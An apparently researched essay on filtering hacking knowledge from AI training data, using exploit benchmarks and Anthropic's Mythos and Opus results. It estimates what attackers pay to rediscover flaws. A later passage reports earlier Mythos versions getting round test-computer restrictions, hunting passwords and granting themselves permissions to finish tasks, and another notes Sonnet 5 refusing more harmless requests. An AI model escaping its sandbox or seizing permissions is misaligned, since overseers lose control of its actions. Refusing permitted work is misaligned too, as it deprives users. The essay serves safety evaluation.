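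However, ordinary code made up 14.9% of the training data, compared with 0.25% for security papers, and Roland and colleagues never removed the code. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, and a model that predicts security papers poorly may still be able to find a missing check in a program. They warned that there may be no method that cleanly separates an unwanted ability from a wanted one if the two overlap too much.

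As of December 2026, no published study has removed exploits and other hacking text from a model's training data and then tested how well the model could carry out attacks. The belief that filtering would work poorly for hacking is therefore an inference from other experiments. That inference seems sound to the extent that hacking skill comes from code, but nobody has measured how much of it does.

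A related experiment by Roland and colleagues is discouraging for anyone who wants to filter out hacking. They removed the labels from half of their data, so the filter missed some of the material on unwanted subjects. The filtered model then predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. A filter for hacking would probably miss a lot, because people discuss security flaws in many ordinary conversations about code.

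### Feedback

Filtering works better when a model can't easily rediscover the removed information, which depends partly on how quickly it finds out whether a guess is right. Suppose a deleted procedure has four unknown details, each with ten possible values. If every test shows which details are right, the model can find them one at a time in at most 40 tests. If a test shows only whether the whole procedure worked, the model may need 10,000.

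Software tends to let a searcher learn from each failed attempt. A program that crashes leaves a record of where it crashed, and the searcher can run it again within seconds. Many laboratory experiments reveal less, because a culture that fails to grow gives few clues about which step was wrong. They also take longer to repeat. If a software test takes a minute, 40 tests take 40 minutes and 10,000 take about a week. If a laboratory test takes a week, 40 tests take most of a year and 10,000 take nearly two centuries.

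Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. No biologist would want an assistant that needed 367 attempts, but an attacker with a copy of the target's software can let a model make hundreds of attempts overnight. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for weak skill more easily in hacking than in biology.

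The advantage shrinks when the attacker can't get a copy. Wallace and colleagues noted that needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. A bank's staff, for example, may notice the third failed attempt and block any more. Biology also isn't always slow. Tools like Evo 2, which makes predictions about viruses on a computer, could give researchers and attackers quick feedback if they became accurate enough, but so far they aren't.

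### Materials and technique

Someone who knows how to make a dangerous pathogen still has to obtain materials and equipment, handle them safely and develop the practical skill to do the work. OpenAI tried to measure this last part by asking scientists to write down unpublished laboratory procedures they had used. It then asked models to diagnose what had gone wrong when someone carried out a step badly, though a person with a perfect answer would still have to do the laboratory work.

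A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and code works the same way whoever runs it. There are practical obstacles, such as the need for untraceable servers, but a determined person can rent or steal most of what is needed. A leaky filter is therefore more dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology. If 10% of the relevant knowledge survives in a biology model, a novice still has to get through the laboratory work, but if enough survives for a model to write one working exploit, there may be nothing else in the way.

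The need for lab technique can also count against filtering in biology. If a lack of technique stops most would-be attackers, a model trained on the published facts adds less danger than its quiz scores suggest, and filtering out those facts protects less. Physical barriers make biology safer with or without a filter, but they don't make the filter more effective.

### Facts that go out of date

A filter can remove only what existed when the developer collected the training data. The training data for gpt-oss ended in June 2024 and the models came out in August 2025, so a perfect exploit filter would have removed only exploits that were at least fourteen months old at release. Filtering would not have stopped newer exploits from reaching the models through a browser or a user.

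Facts about a pathogen stay true and a method that worked in 1990 generally still works, so a developer who filters it out of the training data has removed it for the life of the model. An exploit loses value as owners install the fix, though old ones are still worth filtering out because some machines stay unpatched for years. But the most valuable exploits at any time are the newest, which a filter can't remove because they appear after the training data is collected.

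No experiment has compared the two fields, so this argument rests on how they work. It helps explain why skill matters more in hacking. A biologist can use the same protocol for decades, but a hacker has to keep finding new flaws as the old ones disappear. A model therefore has to be able to find new flaws to stay useful to hackers.

### Looking the facts up

A model with a search engine does not need to remember much. *Deep Ignorance* showed this for biology in its test with supplied abstracts, and GPT-4's success at hacking once it had descriptions of the flaws showed something similar. O'Brien and colleagues replied that if dangerous information is that easy to find, people can search for it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for an agent that reads twenty pages, notices that two of them disagree, and then writes and tests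 the code.

On this one property, biology may be the harder domain to protect. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, browsing was one of the main reasons for the improvement in biology but gave almost no help with hacking. The biology tests mostly asked for answers, so a model in 2025 could use better information immediately, while hacking required it to act on the information, which it often couldn't do. As models get better at long tasks, searching should probably help hackers more.

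A company that runs its own model could filter the training data and then give trusted users access to a database of the deleted material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested. This seems workable in biology, where the material is a fairly stable body of papers. A hacking database would need daily updates, and much of it would already be public.

### Who else needs the knowledge

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, later described how a company might offer two versions of a model. Nearly everyone would get the version trained on filtered data, which would have perhaps a first-year doctoral student's knowledge of the sensitive subject. The company would train the second version on the removed material and offer it to scientists who registered. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, because few people work on dangerous viruses.

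The same division would affect many more people in software. Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI models, and anyone who writes a login page needs to know how people break into one. Security staff also attack their own systems to find weaknesses before somebody else does. The terms that Lee and colleagues used to spot practical hacking text included Metasploit, nmap and Burp Suite, all standard tools for this testing. A filter built on that list would remove much of the text that defenders learn from.

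A division is still possible in principle. Most programmers need to recognise and repair flaws, but few ever have to write a working exploit. Roland and colleagues proposed a way to serve both groups from one model. During training, material on each sensitive subject mainly updates a small separate block of weights, which the company can switch off for users who don't need it. In their tests, switching off a block worked about as well as filtering. But this depends on exploit writing being separable from recognising flaws, which none of their experiments tested.

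### Doubts about biology too

Early in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Deleting only very specific information had made relatively little difference to what its models could do, and deleting more had given mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would probably remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected the problem to grow as models did more research with tools. Anthropic had tried to extend its filtering to cover this, but the filtering did not provide enough assurance.

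O'Brien wanted more evidence before accepting this. Anthropic had not said how carefully it had built the filter, how much related knowledge the models lost, or whether it had tested them with quizzes or with realistic tasks. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, a step that had prevented most of the side effects in *Deep Ignorance*.

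Nobody outside Anthropic can check the answers to these questions, but the published results mostly fit Jerry Wei's account. The cautious filter that Chen and colleagues chose left two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place, and halving gpt-oss's biology data had no visible effect. The strongest results came from much broader deletions. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about one document in twelve, and the medical experiments tried to remove all of medicine, not just a dangerous part of it.

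The two domains therefore look more alike than they did in August 2025. If Jerry Wei is right, narrow filtering does little in biology for large models, and it probably does even less in cybersecurity. Broad filtering can work in biology, at least for small models, though it makes them somewhat less useful to biologists. In cybersecurity, it would mean deleting a great deal of text about programming, which no company that sells coding assistants is likely to accept.

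O'Brien was more hopeful about cybersecurity than this comparison suggests. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, O'Brien was particularly interested in filtering offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. O'Brien wrote that this was plausibly difficult, but that biology had seemed difficult too. O'Brien's biology experiments began with little more than a list of words, and a similar first experiment on exploit write-ups would not require much more.

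## Models that find flaws and write their own exploits, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before models of similar ability became common. The earlier work on unlearning and filtering involved removing knowledge from fairly weak models, whereas Anthropic tested a strong model and often gave it nothing about its target except the program itself.

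### Exploits for known flaws

The clearest comparison with earlier models comes from tests on the web browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic already sold to the public, had found a batch of flaws in version 147, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed them in version 148. When Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 try to turn these flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, given the same exercise, produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

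Anthropic described the test's design in the model's system card, a document of test results that it published with the model. The model made 250 attempts to exploit Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. It made five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. An attempt succeeded if the model could read a secret and copy it to another folder, which a web page should never be able to do. The testers had left out the browser's *sandbox*, which keeps a page's code away from the rest of the computer, and other defences, so the exploits would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user's browser.

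Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from, so Anthropic also ran the test without them. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, taken from *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card's charts.

| Model | Full control, all flaws | Full control, top two removed | At least partial control, all flaws | At least partial control, top two removed |
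|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 | about 0 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4 | 4.4 | 84.0 | 85.2 |

Removing two flaws cut Mythos Preview's rate of full control about sixteenfold, so the particular flaws available mattered a great deal. Mozilla could have blocked nearly all of the 181 exploits by fixing just those two. But Mythos Preview without the two best flaws still did better than Opus 4.6 with them. At these rates, Opus 4.6 needs 125 attempts per exploit when it has every flaw, and Mythos Preview needs 23 when it lacks the best ones. (The weaker Sonnet 4.6 improved when the two flaws disappeared. Anthropic's guess is that it could recognise them as promising but not use them, and it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.)

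Carlini and colleagues also tested N-days in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-handling flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked which ones it could probably exploit, and it chose 40. They then asked for exploits that would turn an ordinary user into an administrator, and more than half of the attempts worked without human help after the request. One of the harder exploits combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The human exploit writers in RAND's study typically needed 22 days.

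The model chose the 40 flaws itself, so the result shows only that it could exploit more than 20 of the 100. These exploits also help only someone who already has an account on the machine. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over the network. Because Linux has several layers of defence, Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans, so these tests produced no Linux equivalent of EternalBlue.

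*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from two harder tests that academic researchers released that spring. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and supplies the patch for each. With V8's own defences switched on, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of them. Only one other model on the public scoreboard gained full control, through two flaws, and it needed private supporting software. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of programs and allows two hours for each. Its standard version leaves the main defences off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

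In all these tests, the model started with a crash, a description or a patch. In the 2025 tests, such descriptions often made little difference to weak models. In the newer tests, a stronger model given the same information as a weaker one produced ten times as many exploits in ExploitGym and about ninety times as many in the Firefox test.

### Why zero-days are the cleanest evidence

A model can get information about a published flaw from the request or from its training data. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview draw on its training data for a few of the Linux flaws, when it referred to exploit walkthroughs that other people had published. They doubted that memorization explained the results in general, because the model wrote exploits of similar difficulty for new flaws, but a test on known flaws can't rule it out.

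When a model finds a zero-day, a flaw nobody had reported, it must have done so by examining the program, because its training data contained no description of the flaw. Withholding specifics could not have prevented the discovery, since there was no document about the flaw to filter out of the training data and no memory of one for an unlearning method to remove.

The argument is limited because a model may find a new flaw with old techniques. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that Mythos Preview's exploits relied on well-understood methods, but replied that most human attackers also reuse known kinds of flaw. Zero-days are therefore strong evidence against removing only specific exploits, but weaker evidence against deleting every text that could teach a model how exploitation works in general.

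Carlini and colleagues used a simple search method. They put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection, so the model could not look anything up, and gave the model a short paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they had the model rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain one. They then started a separate agent on each file, most promising first. Another copy of the model checked the reports and discarded trivial ones.

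They ran a larger test on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that also supplied CyberGym's flaws. They ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 points where these projects accept input, and graded the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

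Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker may need only one. Results at the lower tiers improved much less. Mythos Preview produced two to four times as many basic crashes as the older models, depending on how one reads their counts, whereas the older models had never reached tier 5. On this ladder, exploit development therefore appears to have improved more than vulnerability discovery.

Cheng and colleagues also guarded against models recalling known attacks from their training data. They tested the models on 12 *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Thieves had robbed all 12 after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of every model in the test. Working on a simulated copy, with up to eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in all 12. Its simulated thefts totaled $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's.

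### The OpenBSD flaw and what it cost

The best-known find was in OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system whose old code Ozment had studied in 2005. The flaw dated from around 1998, and reviewers had missed it for 27 years.

OpenBSD had a flaw in how it keeps track of data that goes missing on a network. The receiving computer reports which numbered pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD checked one end of each reported range but not the other. That was normally harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the same number was both below one limit and above a higher one. This was possible because the numbers roll over, so comparisons between them go wrong when they are extremely far apart. The missing check allowed a number that far out of range, so an attacker could crash the machine remotely and repeatedly, but could not take control of it.

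Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and this was the most serious flaw they found. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

The larger figure is the better estimate of regeneration cost. Even if somebody had kept this flaw secret for years, anyone else with access to the model could have expected to spend about $20,000 rediscovering it, if one run in a thousand finds it. The novice with $3,000 from the earlier example could buy about 150 runs at $20 each, and would have a 14% chance of finding the flaw.

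An attacker who would accept any flaw has even better odds, because the same runs also produced several dozen other findings. If 40 runs in a thousand produce something, 150 runs will almost certainly produce at least one finding. Most of the other findings were less serious than the crash, and some may have been useless to an attacker, so the chance of getting a valuable one is somewhere between the chance of finding the crash and near certainty.

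These sums treat every run as equally likely to succeed, although each agent was searching a different file. Most of the money went on files that did not contain the flaw, so a hint about which file to search is worth a lot. After Anthropic published its account, several companies that sell flaw-finding tools tried to measure how much such a hint helps.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested two publicly available models, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When given the right file to search, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, for under $30 a file, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, in all three runs.

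Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported less success on the same two flaws. Semgrep gave five models the whole file and a simple request, eight times each. None fully identified the OpenBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 missed it every time. When given only the faulty function, Opus 4.6 identified most of the mistake in seven tries and all of it in the eighth. The two companies' results for Opus 4.6 probably differ because they organised the search differently. Vidoc had the model divide the file into sections and gave each section to a separate agent, which could also read the rest of the code. This seems to have provided much of the benefit of showing the model only the faulty function, and an attacker can do it without knowing anything about the flaw.

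Small open models can do some of this too. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function with some context, and all eight spotted the flaw. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep objected that Fort's prompts had described how the flaws worked, so they tested recognition. Fort's company, AISLE, later partly answered this in *System Over Model*, which reports that small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw when they scanned the code without anyone selecting the function for them. AISLE sells a system that combines various models, so it has a commercial reason to argue that the choice of model matters little.

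Exploiting a flaw was still much harder than recognising it. Mythos Preview wrote, with no help after the first request, an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues noted that another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. Vidoc did not attempt to write an exploit, and Fort's models only described how they would write one.

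### Users without security training

Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that let an outsider run programs on a machine. They left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

If that is typical, the novice in the invented example no longer needs a ready-made exploit. But the report is an anecdote and gives no count of the nights that produced nothing. The engineers were also professional programmers at the company that built the model. They had its tools and presumably few limits on spending. Someone who has never programmed may not know what to ask for or how to tell whether the answer works.

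Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that early outside users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's comparable model, still needed a lot of expertise. They got the best results when experienced researchers directed the model and checked its findings. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview very strong at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked, and said the model sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, was not reassured, because the expertise needed is knowledge of how attacks work, which attackers have.

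The two accounts are consistent if the model does most of the technical work and a person still has to choose targets and judge results. That would help experienced criminals immediately. How much it would help beginners depends on how often the model's judgement is good enough. Nobody had published a controlled trial on beginners by June.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic tested its own product, so independent measurements are stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview before its announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos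 Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, was two or three months ahead.

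Some critics had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. The first outside testers had an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and Glasswing's members received a considerably better one in April. Several older tests had also become too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

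The evidence on vulnerability discovery was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public catalogue rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and a big increase in spending on searches would have raised the number with an older model too. Epoch AI could not say how many more flaws Mythos Preview would find on a fixed budget.

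Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was an unusually hard test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools, though curl may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. The companies in Project Glasswing were not neutral judges, because they had received free credits.

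Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers only flaws like the Lunary one in BountyBench, where a user could get past a permission check by changing an identifier. Mythos Preview ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found, behind an open model that cost $4.29 a run. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mythos Preview was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Still, it suggests that a model can be far ahead at writing exploits without being ahead at finding every kind of flaw.

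False alarms were the most common complaint. Palo Alto Networks, which usually finds 5 to 10 flaws a month, found 75 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but about 30% of the reports across its products were false. According to Axios, the false-alarm rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems. The networking company Cisco wrote that frontier models produce plausible claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". The problem was extreme in the small models Fort tested. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function, five reported a vulnerability in it at least once in three tries.

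Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious. It thought this might be the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws, since human checking is expensive. The model's skill at writing exploits probably helps, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

False alarms matter less to an attacker than to a defender. A company has to examine every credible report and may waste days on false ones, whereas an attacker can test each candidate on a copy of the program and keep whatever works. Automatic tools can check suspected memory-handling flaws almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues had sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, all of them real bugs. Flaws in a program's logic are harder to check automatically, so false alarms could slow attackers more there.

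### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. They attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argued that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

AISI came to a similar view after testing GPT-5.5. It took the arrival of a comparable model from another developer as a sign that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview was slightly higher. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete the simulated company attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

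The speed of progress gives this reading some support. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 that length was doubling every 4.7 months for security tasks. Figures from the research group METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks. Skills that grow at about the same pace may well have the same cause. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the security trend by a wide margin, which a shared long-run trend doesn't explain.

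The rival explanation is *cyber-specific training*, which means training a model on security tasks as well as on general coding and reasoning. Developers do much of a model's later training by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Attacks suit this method because feedback is quick and open-source software provides many targets. Companies that train models on programming already have most of the infrastructure they would need. On this view, sudden leaps in one skill usually come from targeted training, as they did in competition mathematics and programming, and Mythos Preview was probably the first model trained seriously on attacks.

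People with no inside information inferred this from the pattern of results, and it contradicts the most natural reading of Anthropic's statement. However, "explicitly" would still be accurate if the company had included security exercises among many other tasks without aiming for the ability that resulted.

Mythos Preview may also have learned a little hacking from tasks that had nothing to do with security. Anthropic reported that earlier versions sometimes tried to get round the restrictions on their test computers, searched for passwords and gave themselves extra permissions, usually to finish a task that a user had set. The company's staff had seen loosely similar shortcuts during training, and the model could have learned from any that training rewarded. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this happened often enough to matter, and such shortcuts are probably much simpler than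 a browser exploit.

AISI found that the newer of the two versions of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. The versions presumably share the same pretraining, so much of the lead over GPT-5.5 seems to have come from later training. That counts against the idea that a bigger model trained on more text was enough by itself. But later training includes general programming tasks too, so the result does not settle whether the danger lies in specific exploits or in general security skill.

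Anthropic could answer much of the question by publishing how many security tasks it used and when. It could also train two copies of the same pretrained model identically, except that only one practises attacks, and compare their exploits. If general skill is the cause, the two should do about equally well as long as their programming scores match. If cyber-specific training is the cause, the copy without it should do much worse on tests like Firefox 147 despite programming equally well. A smaller experiment would be to give a weaker open model extensive practice at attacks. If cyber-specific training is the cause, that model should improve greatly, and other developers should be able to reach Mythos Preview's level without a model of its size.

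If the jump came from practice at attacks, developers can leave that practice out of training and keep most of what makes the model useful, although a competitor or a criminal group could add it back. If it came from general skill, leaving out security tasks would do little to reduce the danger. Anthropic has since tried leaving security tasks out of the training of some of its public models.

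## Models trained without cybersecurity tasks, April to September 2026

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic released four public models after trying to reduce their hacking ability in training, or at least not deliberately trying to improve it. Over the same months, its models became much better at programming. This is the nearest thing so far to an experiment on whether a developer can hold back one ability while general ability grows. The evidence is messy because Anthropic has published no results for an otherwise identical model with different security training.

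### Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It wrote that it had tried, during training, to reduce the model's hacking ability more than its other abilities. Bathgate's news report *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* described the model as toned down, but Anthropic had said only that it experimented with this. Anthropic didn't explain its method. It may have dropped security exercises, deleted security text or used some form of unlearning, so nobody outside the company can tell which method the results are evidence about.

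The results show little sign of a reduction. On CyberGym, where a model receives a short description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.7's successor, Opus 4.8, gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The drop from Opus 4.6 is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on a test of web search, which Anthropic had no reason to suppress, so a small drop on one test is weak evidence of a deliberate reduction.

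On the Firefox 147 test, where a model tries to turn known crashes into exploits, Opus 4.7 gained at least partial control in 35.2% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in the April results. Full exploits were rare for both models, at 1.2% and 0.8% respectively.

Anthropic's efforts may still have had an effect. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming than Opus 4.6, so its CyberGym score might have risen by several points without them. Testing this would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts. They did not, however, bring the model's hacking ability below that of the previous version.

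### Leaving out the practice

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train its next three models on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, both state this. The card for Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May, does not mention the subject. The launch post for Opus 5, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, says the company "intentionally avoided" such training for both Opus models.

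A model that never practises on security tasks still reads about hacking in its pretraining text and still practises ordinary programming.

Sonnet 5 is the only one of the three whose score fell on a security test. It triggered 52.7% of the flaws in CyberGym, against 65.2% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. It improved on the other tests, finding at least one flaw in 54.5% of the programs in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, up from 31.6%, and gaining partial control in 33 of 250 Firefox attempts, up from 22. Only the CyberGym result looks like what a lack of security practice should produce.

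Sonnet 5's CyberGym score may have dropped because the model declined some of the tasks. Anthropic had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous requests, but a model can also refuse by itself. The company reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, and also refused more harmless ones. If refusals explain the drop, it is weak evidence about the model's skill.

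### Two tests of different skills

Two newer tests separate the parts of an attack better than CyberGym does. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) objected to counting a crash as a successful exploit. *ExploitBench* uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all dating from 2024 or later. For each flaw, the model gets a short description and the patch, and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, to get as far as it can.

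Lee and Brumley divided the route to a full exploit into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Tier | What the model has achieved | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Made V8 run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Made the flawed version misbehave where the repaired one does not | 24 | 27 | 37 |
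| 3 | Gained controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| 2 | Reached beyond the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | Run code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Cheng and colleagues reported 21 full exploits for Mythos Preview instead of 18, perhaps because they counted more attempts. Software does all the grading and hides new random secrets for every run, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer or reusing an address that worked once. The task is hard, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each of these flaws. Attempts by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average.

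ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and measures how well it develops an exploit. CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out a whole operation. The model has to put dependent steps in the right order, choose between routes, keep to constraints and recover when something goes wrong. The simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the intruder, and employees, some more careful about security than others. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents but wrote them from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have read the solutions. Anthropic uses nine of the scenarios.

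### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

On 9 June, between the releases of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to a small number of vetted organisations. The table compares Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with the request filters off. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets no hint about any flaw.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
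|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits on about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Anthropic has published two figures for Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give 38.5%, while the card for Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 give 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the failure rate. The higher figure seems more likely to be the success rate, because Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 slightly ahead of Sonnet 5 on this test, and Sonnet 5 succeeded on 54.5% of the targets.

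Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the company presented the gap as a deliberate result of avoiding security training. The figures fit that account, with Opus 5 reaching 99% of Mythos 5's score on finding flaws but only 31% to 75% on tests that require a finished exploit.

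The 99% may overstate how close the two models are. OSS-Fuzz counts any memory-handling crash as a success, and Mythos Preview, which is weaker than Mythos 5, had already reached 76.7%. If most of the remaining targets are too hard for any current model, the test can't distinguish the best models.

Every attempt on the Firefox test starts from crashes that an earlier model had found, so it doesn't measure how well a model finds flaws, though Anthropic also cited it as evidence that Opus 5 was good at this. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 of 250 attempts, against 225 for Mythos 5. The result shows that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at the early part of exploit development but falls behind later. On ExploitBench, too, Opus 5 completed an average of 10.1 of the 16 steps when prompted to keep going, compared with 10.8 for Mythos 5, but finished a quarter fewer exploits.

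The gap between two models can widen towards the end of an exploit because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 74% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35%. A fairly small difference in general reliability could produce most of the difference in finished exploits, even if neither model had ever practised on a security task.

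The smallest ratio is also the least certain. If the two models were equally good at complete OSS-Fuzz exploits, a split of 17 exploits at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still happen by chance about one time in twenty.

### What the gap is worth to an attacker

Opus 5 succeeds less often than Mythos 5, so an attacker using it needs more attempts to regenerate an exploit. It needs about 4.1 attempts for each full exploit on ExploitBench, compared with 3.1 for Mythos 5, and 1.9 on Firefox 147, compared with 1.1. On OSS-Fuzz, where the model must also find the flaw, Opus 5 produces one complete exploit from about 208 targets, compared with one from 64 for Mythos 5.

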